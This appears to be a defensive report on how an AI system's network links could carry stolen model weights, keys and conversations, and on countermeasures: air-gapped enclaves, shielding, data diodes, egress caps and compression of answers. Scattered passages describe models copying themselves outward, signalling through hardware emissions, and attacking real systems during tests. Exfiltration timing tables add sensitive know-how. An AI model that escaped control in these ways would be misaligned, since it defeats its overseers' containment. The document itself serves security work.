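# Communication links in AI systems as routes for stealing models and data

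## The links of an AI system and what can be taken through them

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which are housed by the thousand in data centres. Most users reach them from a phone or laptop, over a radio connection and the internet. Each stage of that path is a communication link, which consists of a cable, fibre or radio channel and the hardware and software at its two ends. These links carry questions in and answers out, but they can also be used for exfiltration, the unauthorised sending of data out of a protected system. The most valuable data to take is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy can run it.

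Smaller models also run directly on phones, laptops and robots. The weights are then stored on the user's device, and the links nearest to them are the device's radios and ports.

### One request, from a phone to a rack and back

Suppose someone asks a chatbot a question through wireless earbuds. The earbuds send the person's voice to a phone over Bluetooth, a short-range radio. The phone then sends the request on over a stronger radio, usually Wi-Fi to a router when indoors and the cellular connection elsewhere. The phone handles the cellular connection with its baseband, a separate processor with its own software. The phone also has a USB port, which plays no part in the request but carries data as well as power, and people plug things into it without much thought. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), mentions a USB cable sold for $180 that can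 give full remote control of a device.

The request travels from the router or mast across the networks of one or more carriers. The app normally encrypts it, so the carriers can see its destination, size and timing but cannot read the words. Size and timing can still reveal some information about the request. Engineers call this a side channel, which is a leak through timing, size, power use or emissions rather than through the content itself.

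NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a reference design for cloud companies that build with NVIDIA chips, is a reasonable guide to the data centre's layout. A group of machines with firewalls connects the data centre to the outside world. Four networks sit behind these machines, and the request may travel on three of them.

It enters on the public-facing network, or front end, which joins all parts of the building. In the GB300 version of the design, each compute tray, a server with four accelerators, has a 400 Gbit/s connection to this network. Users' requests are a small part of the load. In a training cluster, the front end also carries incoming datasets, saved copies of the model, logs, monitoring and management access, according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the traffic that training produces.

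The request then reaches the accelerators. A large model does not fit on one chip, so it is split across several, which exchange intermediate results for every word the model processes or generates. Chips in the same rack do this over NVLink, NVIDIA's proprietary connection. Chips in different racks use the cluster interconnect, which runs on Ethernet or on InfiniBand, a network technology from supercomputing, and gives each accelerator in a GB300 tray a dedicated 800 Gbit/s. The links need this speed because text takes up much more space inside a model. The model splits text into tokens, which are pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In *Kimi K3*, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the list has 7,168 entries. At one byte per entry, a token that took four or five bytes on the phone takes about 7 kB in the model.

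Training loads the interconnect far more heavily. Avesani and colleagues show that when several copies of a model train in parallel, they exchange corrections as large as the model itself at every update. A transfer the size of the weights is therefore routine on the interconnect, but it would be unusual at the firewall, where most outbound traffic is answers to users.

Data usually moves between servers by remote direct memory access. One machine's network card reads and writes another machine's memory without going through the operating system. In accelerator clusters, it can also reach the accelerators' memory, which holds the weights while the model runs. A monitoring program running in the server's operating system would probably detect little of this traffic.

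NVIDIA's cloud design puts storage on the front-end network, but other clusters give it a separate network. *DualPath* (2026), a paper on serving AI agents, describes servers with eight accelerators, each with a 400 Gbit/s network card, and one more card of up to 400 Gbit/s used only for storage. The disks hold datasets and saved copies of models, which run to several terabytes. They also hold the key-value cache, a model's working record of a conversation so far. A user's conversation can therefore cross the storage network and be stored on disk in numerical form.

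Administrators configure and repair the machines over a management network. The request never travels over this network, but the network reaches every tray through a 1 Gbit/s port. On a typical server, such a port connects to the management controller, a small computer on the server's board that works even when the server is off. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists a switch for this purpose with 48 ports at 1 Gbit/s and four at 100 Gbit/s, so only the links to the trays are slow. The same clusters have a second management segment, which NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* calls the in-band network. Its switches run at up to 800 Gbit/s.

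The last link is the fibre between sites. Companies copy models to several regions to serve users there, and they move data and backups over the same lines. Sources disagree on whether training can also be spread over distant sites. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that it cannot, because the accelerators in a training cluster must exchange data within microseconds or at most a few milliseconds, and even a one-millisecond round trip limits the cluster to a radius of about 50 km. *ScaleAcross* (2026) proposes network designs for such training across several data centres. Copies of the weights already cross the fibre occasionally, but if training spreads across sites, transfers as large as the model could cross it routinely, giving a thief who has tapped the fibre more opportunities.

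The answer goes back the way the request came, through the firewalls and over the internet to the phone.

### What a thief may want

Most lists of what can be stolen from an AI system put the weights first because, as RAND explains, they condense everything that was expensive about making the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Data and research add to those costs. Running a stolen copy is cheap by comparison, and RAND put the cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Thiergart (2025) adds, in a talk in *Security*, that a thief can remove the developer's safety training, and that nobody then controls what the model does or for whom.

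Training data are bulkier. The full training set published for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models, is 21.6 TB. RAND also judges training data less worth guarding, because companies scrape much of them from public sources or buy them from dealers who sell to others too. That reasoning applies to web text, but much less to medical records, private messages, or footage from household robots.

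Users' conversations take up little space, and the literature on protecting models contains little about them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, counts a model's inputs and outputs among the critical assets. It does so because an attacker could poison the inputs or use the outputs for distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. A user who asked about an illness or a debt has a simpler worry, which is that someone else will read the conversation.

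Keys and passwords are the smallest targets. A 256-bit encryption key takes up only 32 bytes. A key is useful only with what it unlocks, so stealing one is usually a step towards a larger theft.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers another asset, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief hardly needs a communication link to steal them, because they can leak in a conversation or from a screen that a visitor can see. Thiergart notes that a secret of this kind may be a couple of lines of code.

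### Getting in and carrying out

Most thefts through a network need a way in and a way out, which can be different links. A slow link is enough to get in, because a stolen password or a malicious message fits in a few kilobytes. Capacity matters more on the way out, because the amount of data can be much larger. An attacker might enter through a flaw in the Wi-Fi of an engineer's laptop and send the weights out through the data centre's front end, even if the equipment there has no flaw. An employee with legitimate access needs only a way out.

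An eavesdropper taps a fibre or records a radio signal and collects the data as they pass, without entering the system or sending anything from it. Encryption is the natural defence, but it does little against an intruder who already controls the machine at the end of the link, where the data are unencrypted. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a system in a given time, does hamper an intruder who wants the model weights, but it does nothing to keep that intruder out.

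The links matter most once a model is in service. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* describes deployment as the phase in which connections to outside networks make a model a prime target. Some of these connections have to stay, because customers need them to use the model.

### The size rule and the time rule

The size of a set of weights follows from one multiplication:

size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

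A model with a trillion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number (two bytes), takes up 2 TB. The largest *K2-Horizon* model has 375 billion parameters, and its files total 758 GB, close to the 750 GB expected at two bytes per parameter. The model uses only 23 billion of those parameters for any one token, but a thief needs all of them. The small models in the family are larger than this estimate. The one with 7 billion parameters takes up 18 GB instead of 14 GB.

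Developers increasingly store weights with fewer bits, which leaves less data for a thief to move. Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter. Its developers trained it to work with 4-bit weights, which should reduce it to 1.4 TB, but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 TB. The difference comes at least partly from scaling factors that the format stores with each small block of numbers. A thief can compress a model further before sending it, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats the compression ratio as one of the quantities that determine how long a theft takes.

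The time rule is a division:

time = size in bits ÷ rate in bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. The table applies the rule to a terabyte of weights, to the K2-Horizon training set and to a conversation of 10,000 characters, or about 10 kB.

| Rate | A link of roughly this speed | 1 TB of weights | 21.6 TB of training data | A 10 kB conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | One accelerator's network card | 20 seconds | 7 minutes | Under a millisecond |
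| 1 Gbit/s | A server's management port | 2.2 hours | 2 days | Under a millisecond |
| 100 Mbit/s | A good home connection | 22 hours | 20 days | Under a millisecond |
| 1 Mbit/s | Bluetooth | 93 days | 5.5 years | 0.08 seconds |
| 1,000 bit/s | A covert channel | 254 years | 5,500 years | 80 seconds |

A covert channel sends data through something not meant to carry it, such as radio noise from a cable. At 1,000 bit/s, a 256-bit key takes about a quarter of a second to send. A slow link is therefore enough to steal keys and conversations, but stealing the weights of a large model requires a fast one.

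These figures assume that the link runs at its full nominal rate and carries nothing else. Protocols add overhead, which Avesani and colleagues put at a few per cent between servers and roughly 5 to 10 per cent on PCI Express, the standard connection inside a server. More important, the slowest link on the route limits the speed of the whole transfer. The figure of twenty seconds for a terabyte covers only the move from one machine to another inside the building, and the thief still has to get the data past the firewalls.

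An attacker can also combine links. A GB300 rack has 18 trays, each with a management port, and together those ports could move a terabyte in about seven and a half minutes. Even a slow link can carry a lot if nobody notices it, since a steady 1 Mbit/s comes to almost 4 TB in a year. The speed needed to steal a model depends on the model's size. The small K2-Horizon model is 18 GB and could be copied over a 100 Mbit/s home connection in 24 minutes, so a model on a phone or laptop is a different problem from one in a data centre.

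### Attackers and security levels

Whether an attacker could exploit a given link depends on the attacker's money and skill. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to withstand that class.

| Class | Scale of one operation | Typical actors | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
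| OC1 | One person with limited training, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Intelligence agencies in their standard operations | SL4 |
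| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates together in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same, although an insider has far less money than a syndicate and far better access.

RAND words its claim about the highest level more cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks in question, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them. The measures for links also get stricter as the levels rise. At SL2 the owner never sends the weights over public or unencrypted channels. At SL3 authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits the output rate, and confidential computing, which is hardware that keeps data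 encrypted in memory and shields it from the machine's operator. At SL5 the owner keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies in production use, and disables most communication in the hardware itself.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The 32 experts it interviewed largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. For the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nobody publishes which levels the companies have reached. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, guessed in May 2025 that most leading laboratories had about finished SL2 and were working towards SL3, with some still much lower. The task force, the industry group behind the draft standard, wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028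 or 2029.

### Four views of what to do

People who work on protecting AI systems disagree about which measures should come first. Their positions overlap, and the SL5 draft combines isolation, a bandwidth limit and encryption.

Those who want to cut the links favor the air gap that Thiergart and colleagues prescribe, meaning no network connection of any kind to the outside. The weights would be kept in weight enclaves, even more isolated parts of the inner network where the systems with direct access to the weights run.

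Capping a link means allowing the connection but limiting what may leave through it. This approach relies on two facts that *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists as advantages for the defender: model weights are large, and a model's normal output is predictable.

People who want to encrypt the links, and the memory at both ends, rely on confidential computing and attestation. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as a next step. Attestation is a signed proof from a chip of its identity and the software it is running.

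Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that every class of attacker, including hobbyists, can use exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and simple deception. This is an argument for guarding those routes before communication links.

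## The case for cutting the links

Cutting a link removes a route that any other defense would leave open to attack. A firewall uses software to decide what to let through, and software has flaws. RAND cites 21 high-severity flaws that researchers reported over nine years in OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet traffic. An earlier RAND study found that outsiders took five years or more to notice half of the secret flaws that attack developers had found. A company that relies on a firewall against the most capable states must therefore assume that those states know of flaws unknown to the firewall's maker. Unplugging a cable removes the need to trust software to block traffic. RAND concluded in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

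Cutting the links also protects secrets that a cap on outgoing data cannot. A cap protects model weights because they are large, but a 32-byte key would fit within almost any limit. Without a link, neither the weights nor the key can get out, and an outside attacker cannot send instructions in. Cutting the links also stops an AI model from copying itself to an outside server. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries this as a kind of insider threat.

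The draft standard for SL5 by Thiergart and colleagues, which the SL5 Task Force released as version 0.1 in March 2026, is the fullest plan for cutting the links. It adds to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, and covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that this does not imply endorsement. The standard is meant for a laboratory whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a laboratory to gain more from the research its models do internally than from selling access to them, and much of the design depends on that expectation.

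### From the outer network to the enclaves

The outermost layer is the air-gapped network, which a laboratory would use to train models, do research and run models for its own staff. It can cover several sites, including offices far from the data centre, but the public cannot reach any part of it.

The weight enclaves are inside this network and hold the systems that train a model, run it, fine-tune it or help researchers study its internal workings. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write and try out code interactively. Most other work happens in the wider network. For example, if a model designs an experiment, the experiment runs on a confined machine outside the enclave while the model stays inside. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave.

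Each enclave must fit within one facility. A laboratory may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly. When staff need to move more data out of an enclave than the rate limit allows, such as a full copy of a model, they carry it on encrypted drives.

RAND describes a smaller version of the same idea, a computer or network in a closed room, and allows more freedom inside it. Engineers may run any code on the weights and view any amount of output, as long as the machines have no working external connections and no storage device enters or leaves the room. RAND assumes that people can take very little information out in their heads or on paper. The SL5 draft does not allow this freedom, probably because its enclaves still have a connection to the wider network, which careless or malicious code could use.

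The draft by Thiergart and colleagues does not cut the links between sites. Instead, traffic at the edge of each site passes through inline network encryptors, devices that encrypt everything sent over the line. The draft requires at least two in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw or hidden weakness in one product does not expose the data. Unlike the outer boundary, these links still require trust in the equipment.

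The network also needs outside material, including training data, which first goes to staging areas physically separate from the internal systems. Automatic screening holds back content suspected of being designed to corrupt or mislead a model, and human reviewers examine it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Some harmful data could therefore still get in, even though the air gap removes the live connection to the outside.

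A laboratory can test its isolation by placing software inside the protected system that constantly tries to copy itself and to contact an address on the internet. If the software ever succeeds, the isolation has a gap. RAND recommends this test at SL4 and above.

### Rooms, cables and radio

The draft divides buildings into red and black zones. Staff may store or process protected information only in a red zone, and every machine with network access to that information must be in one. A black zone has no network path to the protected information. The two zones can share a building, but no network may connect them.

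Most of the rules for red zones come from US standards for rooms that hold classified material, called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). A SCIF's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, usually without windows. Alarms cover the entrances and the space inside, and guards must respond within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material.

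| US document | Issuer | What it governs in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 705 and ICS 705-1 (2010) | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Construction, alarms and entry to red zones |
| TEMPEST/1-92 (1992) | National Security Agency (NSA) | Stray signals from equipment |
| NSA 94-106 | NSA | Shielding of racks |
| CNSSI 7003 (2015) | Committee on National Security Systems | Protected cable runs |
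| FIPS 140-3 (2019) | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Quality of the encryptors |

A laboratory would not have to adopt all of ICD 705. The parts it needs depend on whether it wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. Soundproofing, for example, is useful mainly for protecting ideas that researchers discuss aloud, since it does little to stop someone from stealing a terabyte of weights.

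The draft is stricter than the rules for classified rooms in one respect. Those rules require a protected distribution system (a hardened conduit with alarms that makes a cable difficult to reach) only for unencrypted traffic. Thiergart and colleagues require one for all enclave traffic that leaves a red zone, even when it is encrypted. They describe it as a measure for nearby connections. It suits neighbouring buildings far better than sites a thousand kilometres apart, which would have to rely mostly on the encryptors for protection.

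No wireless device may enter a red zone, all equipment must use cables, and staff must physically remove or disable any wireless parts. They must also remove cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment. Removing a part is safer than switching it off, because software might be able to reactivate it. RAND asks for much of this at SL4, where staff take out Wi-Fi modules, antennae, speakers and cameras, and remove USB ports or fill them with epoxy.

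Even a machine without a radio gives off faint radio signals as its circuits work, and an eavesdropper with the right equipment may be able to recover data from them. TEMPEST is the American name for the study of these emissions and the defences against them. The draft calls for shielding around the whole red zone and for equipment that keeps information from leaking through the power lines.

Racks in the enclaves that run protected models need a second layer of shielding. It must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, at frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. That range includes Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and most cellular bands. Thiergart and colleagues give an unusual reason for such thorough shielding: an advanced model might learn to vary its hardware's emissions to communicate with someone outside. They have not settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

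### One-way links

Some data may have to cross a gap regularly, and a data diode allows this in one direction only. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving side has no transmitter, so software there cannot send anything back over the fibre.

A diode's protection depends on its direction. If it points into the protected network, it can deliver datasets and updates without giving the weights a way out, but it will also deliver malicious files. If it points outwards, it keeps attackers from reaching in through the link, but an intruder already inside could use it to send out the weights. In both cases the receiver cannot report missing data, so the sender has to add redundancy or send everything more than once.

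At SL4, RAND recommends diodes for the modest purpose of sending monitoring records to a separate network that has no other connection. An intruder who takes over the monitored system may be able to send false records but cannot delete earlier ones. The SL5 draft mentions one-way hardware only in a passage reprinted from the government catalogue, where it is one option among several. This is a little surprising, because an inward diode seems well suited to the staging areas.

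### What the design costs

Thiergart and colleagues themselves identify several drawbacks. The largest is that training across several sites may become infeasible, because no network may join the enclaves. The main difficulty is that copies of a model training in parallel normally exchange corrections at every update, and couriers carrying drives between sites cannot travel that often. Capacity is less of a problem, since a courier who takes an hour to bring a 2 TB drive to another site averages 4.4 Gbit/s, over four times the speed of a server's management port. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could exchange corrections once a day during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task.

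A laboratory could avoid the couriers if it trusted encrypted long-distance links to connect the enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether anyone can secure such a link against a state, even with several approved encryptors in a row, and they ask readers for evidence either way. They also wonder whether private companies need the NSA's own class of encryptors, which only the government and its contractors can normally obtain.

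The draft design also has no place for machines that customers can reach, which a company needs if it sells access to a model. RAND makes the same exception at SL5. This seriously limits what the air gap can protect because, as RAND points out, a thief can take a less secure copy if one exists. Cutting the links therefore works best for models that a company keeps to itself. For models offered to the public, RAND wants a new kind of secure device that holds the weights and can do little except answer queries. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still presents such dedicated hardware as a proposal.

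The rules would greatly change daily work. Every point of access to the network has to be in a red zone, where two authorised people must always be present. Anyone without the highest of the draft's five grades of clearance needs a constant escort. Taken literally, a researcher who wants to use the network from an office needs either the clearance given to custodians of the weights or a custodian nearby. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures like these, which reduce productivity and collaboration. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict to be even sharper for research ideas, since protecting them at the top levels would also mean restricting where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

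A private company may be unable to do everything the design requires. The draft models its background checks on the US government's, but they can use only sources that employers may lawfully access. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They also list as an open question how much assurance a company would provide by certifying its own red zones, compared with government accreditation. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

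It is hard to say whether the threat justifies these measures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. That is weak evidence of safety, because a competent spy would try to leave no trace. The report also warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A company that waited for a confirmed theft could remain exposed long afterwards, because it could not build shielded rooms at short notice, and the report estimates that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

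### What laboratories have disclosed

Laboratories were far from this design in 2025. In a talk that May, Thiergart said that model weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines, and expected laboratories to move towards keeping copies only in data centres.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of safety goals, reports on an attempt to find out what isolation would involve. The project began in February 2026 as one of several candidates. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), an archive of earlier versions, describes a "mock secure research environment" that would imitate the company's main work at a very small scale under extreme security, to measure the loss of productivity. The plan included physical security and isolated networks, but also "green lines" for limited remote connections, so the networks would not be strictly air-gapped.

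By May, the company said, early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which powerful AI might arrive. It postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that its staff could work on a long list of more ordinary security improvements.

The update of 19 October was more positive. Anthropic had built a prototype and had looked into the systems that would take longest to adapt for air-gapped operation. It spent most of the effort running workloads in prototype environments to learn how much they would reduce productivity, but the update gives no figure. The company did not focus on the corresponding physical security, and it plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". This is some evidence that a laboratory can move its work into an isolated environment. It does little to show whether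 such an environment would withstand an attack by a state, because the prototype lacked most of the rooms, guards and shielding that the SL5 draft relies on.

Anthropic also uses isolation for a narrower purpose, to keep its models from attacking real systems during tests of their hacking skills. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the default setup for these tests, in which there is no internet access and the only link to the outside is the connection to the model itself. Anthropic wrote that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented several incidents in 2026 in which models attacked real systems.

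The task force is now building mock SL5 data centres to test its design, in coordination with leading laboratories, according to MATS, a research training programme. Its target is 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The laboratories may therefore have the models that the draft is meant to protect before they have isolated facilities to keep them in.

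## The case for capping the outbound data rate

A company that sells access to a model needs a link to carry the answers, but it can limit how much data that link carries. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued for such a limit in 2024. Model weights are enormous compared with the text that customers receive and with most things that spies steal, such as emails or source code. A hard limit on outgoing data might therefore prevent a thief from getting the weights out, even after taking over all the servers that run the model, while customers would still get their answers.

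The protection a cap gives depends on how much text the model produces while in service. If all its answers add up to less data than its weights, the company can cap total outbound data below the size of the weights, and nobody can send a full copy over the link. If the answers add up to more, the cap only slows the theft and gives the company more time to notice it.

Greenblatt had an economic reason to expect the totals to be close. A company that planned to run far more tokens through a model in use than in training would usually do better to spend more on training and get a better model. Greenblatt therefore expected a company's best model to process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 20 tokens per parameter. Most of the tokens a model processes in use are input, which never has to leave the data centre,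 so the number of tokens it writes might be roughly as large as its number of parameters. The argument is weaker for cheaper models, which companies train with heavy use in mind.

Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of eight billion people. If software could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, which Greenblatt called optimistic, the books would total 10 TB, a tenth the size of the weights.

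Models have not grown like that, and Kimi K3 takes up only 1.56 TB. Greenblatt later judged the idea somewhat less compelling, because companies had turned to smaller models that reason for longer before they answer. The longer reasoning barely weakens the argument, since users do not normally need to receive it. Greenblatt originally gave a 25% chance that a cap could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that compressing answers and limiting uploads would be useful even if thieves could still steal the model without breaking in.

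An intruder held back by a cap could still run the model on the company's own machines, or use those machines to train a smaller copy that is easier to send. Greenblatt thought the company would probably notice a secret training run, because it would occupy many accelerators for a long time.

### A limit that the server cannot change

A server can limit its own traffic in software, but an intruder who controls the server can switch that software off. A separate device on the cable keeps working, provided the server cannot reconfigure it. The device also has a simpler job than a firewall, so it needs less software that could contain flaws. It counts bits and holds back any that exceed the cap, without having to tell a stolen file from a model's answer, so a thief gains nothing by encrypting or disguising the data.

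*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever the method. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues similarly notes that hardware limits hold even when nobody detects the attempted theft.

A cap on the outbound data rate works only if every route out passes through a device that enforces it. Capping the front end would achieve little if an intruder could send the weights through the management ports instead. Administrators also need a way to set the limit without using a network the intruder might control. The device should count everything it passes on, including the addresses and other labels attached to each message, because an intruder could hide data in those too.

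### Caps in use and in the SL5 draft

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" caps on the traffic leaving the environments that hold its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the caps as part of a set of more than 100 new controls, and as more experimental than most of the others. (AI Safety Level 3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, which is separate from RAND's.) The company reported that studying how data was leaving its systems, which it had to do to set the limits, had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Its security systems can also block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

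Anthropic had not yet achieved the protection Greenblatt had in mind, but it expected to lower the limits "over time" until even a thief who controlled much of its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being caught. It also saw the caps as preparation for air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

Anthropic's later claims for egress limits are modest. In its February 2026 risk report, the company listed them first among ten notable controls and wrote that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". It did not give a rate or say whether separate hardware enforces the limit. Egress limits were still on the list in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next report. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls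 without identifying the six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the egress limits have a known weakness. Both of the company's reports exclude attacks by capable states, and in August the company wrote that no frontier developer could yet withstand them.

Anthropic also serves its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the caps may have to work in data centres that other companies run. In 2025 Anthropic published examples of the controls it requires from such partners, but the examples did not include egress limits.

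The SL5 draft places the cap at the edge of each weight enclave. Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross this boundary. Where that is not so, a laboratory needs other controls. To keep the outputs small, the group suggests using software inside the enclave to strip out the model's reasoning or combine many results into one. It also suggests having a model send out only the outline of an experiment and leave a less capable model in the wider network to carry it out.

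The assumption is easier to meet in an enclave than in a public service, because the enclave has no outside customers. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the limits, but a low cap looks workable. With a cap of 1 Mbit/s, stealing a terabyte would take 93 days. The cap would still allow 10.8 GB out a day, or about 5.4 billion tokens at two bytes each. In a laboratory with a thousand staff, that is 5.4 million tokens per person per day, far more than anyone can read, although AI agents working for those people might use it up.

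### The traffic that a cap has to let through

A public service cannot set the cap below the traffic its customers need. Roy Rinberg, the lead author of the compression paper, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model takes up 1 TB. A cap just high enough for that text would therefore let a thief take the whole model in about a day.

The estimate is probably too low even on its own assumptions. It starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. Rinberg allowed two bytes per token, about enough to send its number in the vocabulary instead of its letters, and put the total at roughly 500 GB, but a trillion tokens at two bytes each is 2 TB. Rinberg also assumed that half the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. With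 the corrected total, OpenAI's output would be 4 TB a day, and the theft would take six hours.

A reader who replied to Rinberg estimated higher figures from Google's token count. Google was processing about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. If a tenth of them were output, the output would be about 7 TB a day, or 700 GB for each of ten data centres. The reader guessed that traffic had since grown sixteenfold, to about 11 TB a day per data centre. The reader settled on a range of 1 to 10 TB for both the daily text output of a data centre and the size of a model, and Rinberg largely agreed. At the extremes of those ranges, a thief would need between 2.4 hours and ten days to send out a model.

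Counting outbound data separately for each data centre helps the defender, because each site can have its own, lower cap. This helps less if an intruder has broken into several sites, because the intruder could send out a different part of the weights from each one.

These times assume that the thief uses the entire cap, which would leave no room for customers' answers, and someone would presumably notice the outage. A thief trying to avoid notice can use only the spare capacity that the company keeps for busy periods, plus whatever they can hide inside ordinary answers. With 1 TB of traffic a day and a cap 20% above that, the spare capacity is 200 GB a day, so stealing a 1 TB model using that alone takes five days. The full-speed times still matter because a thief who can finish before anyone reacts doesn't need to avoid notice.

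These estimates are all for text. A one-megabyte image uses as much of the cap as 500,000 tokens, so a company that also sells images or video might have to serve them from separate machines with their own limit.

### Compressing the answers

Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, propose compressing the answers before the cap applies and decompressing them afterward. This would let the company lower the cap without turning customers away.

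Their method uses the fact that a language model is a machine for predicting text. At every step it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A technique called arithmetic coding turns those probabilities into a code in which likely tokens take up less space:

bits for a token = −log₂(probability of that token)

A token to which the model gave a probability of 50% takes 1 bit to encode. A token with a probability of 98% takes about 0.03 bits, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Without any prediction, each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits.

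The data centre and a machine outside the cap run the same small model. The outside machine makes the same predictions and uses the incoming bits to pick the right token at each step, so it recovers the text exactly. The small model can be one that anyone may download, so its theft would not matter.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on real conversations between people and chatbots, using an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model compressed the text to 0.18 of its original size, counting the original as 17 bits per token. They then trained small add-ons for the model, each on a single topic such as business or fiction. The ratio fell to 0.09 with the right add-on, and to 0.10 when software chose the add-on from the user's question alone. The gain was largest for conversations about code, where the ratio fell from 0.28 to 0.10. By the same measure, the ratio for gzip, a standard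 compression program, was 0.77.

To compress responses much further, the company has to change the answer itself. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus, a large Anthropic model, solve competition mathematics problems and then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible. The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals. After compression, they came to 0.039 of the original size, or 0.034 when the researchers made ten rewrites and kept the one that compressed smallest. Compression worked less well on the rewrites because the predictable phrases had been removed. Picking the most compressible version changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. The researchers did not measure whether the short versions were as clear or as useful for learning as the originals. Rewriting is also unsuitable where the customer needs exact wording, as in a contract.

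If the answers shrink, the cap can be lowered in proportion, so a theft takes 1 ÷ ratio times as long, where the ratio is the answers' new size divided by their old size. The table applies this to a 1 TB model at the lowest and highest traffic in the range above. It includes the yes-or-no question scheme described below, on the unrealistic assumption that the scheme works for every answer.

| Treatment of answers | Ratio | Theft takes longer by a factor of | With 1 TB of text a day | With 10 TB of text a day |
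|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| Lossless, general model | 0.18 | 5.6 | 5.6 days | 13 hours |
| Lossless, with topic add-ons | 0.10 | 10 | 10 days | 1 day |
| Short rewrite | 0.034 | 29 | 29 days | 3 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, short tasks | 0.0037 | 270 | 9 months | 27 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, long tasks | 0.0006 | 1,700 | 4.6 years | 5.5 months |

A thief can compress the weights as well, which would shorten all of these times.

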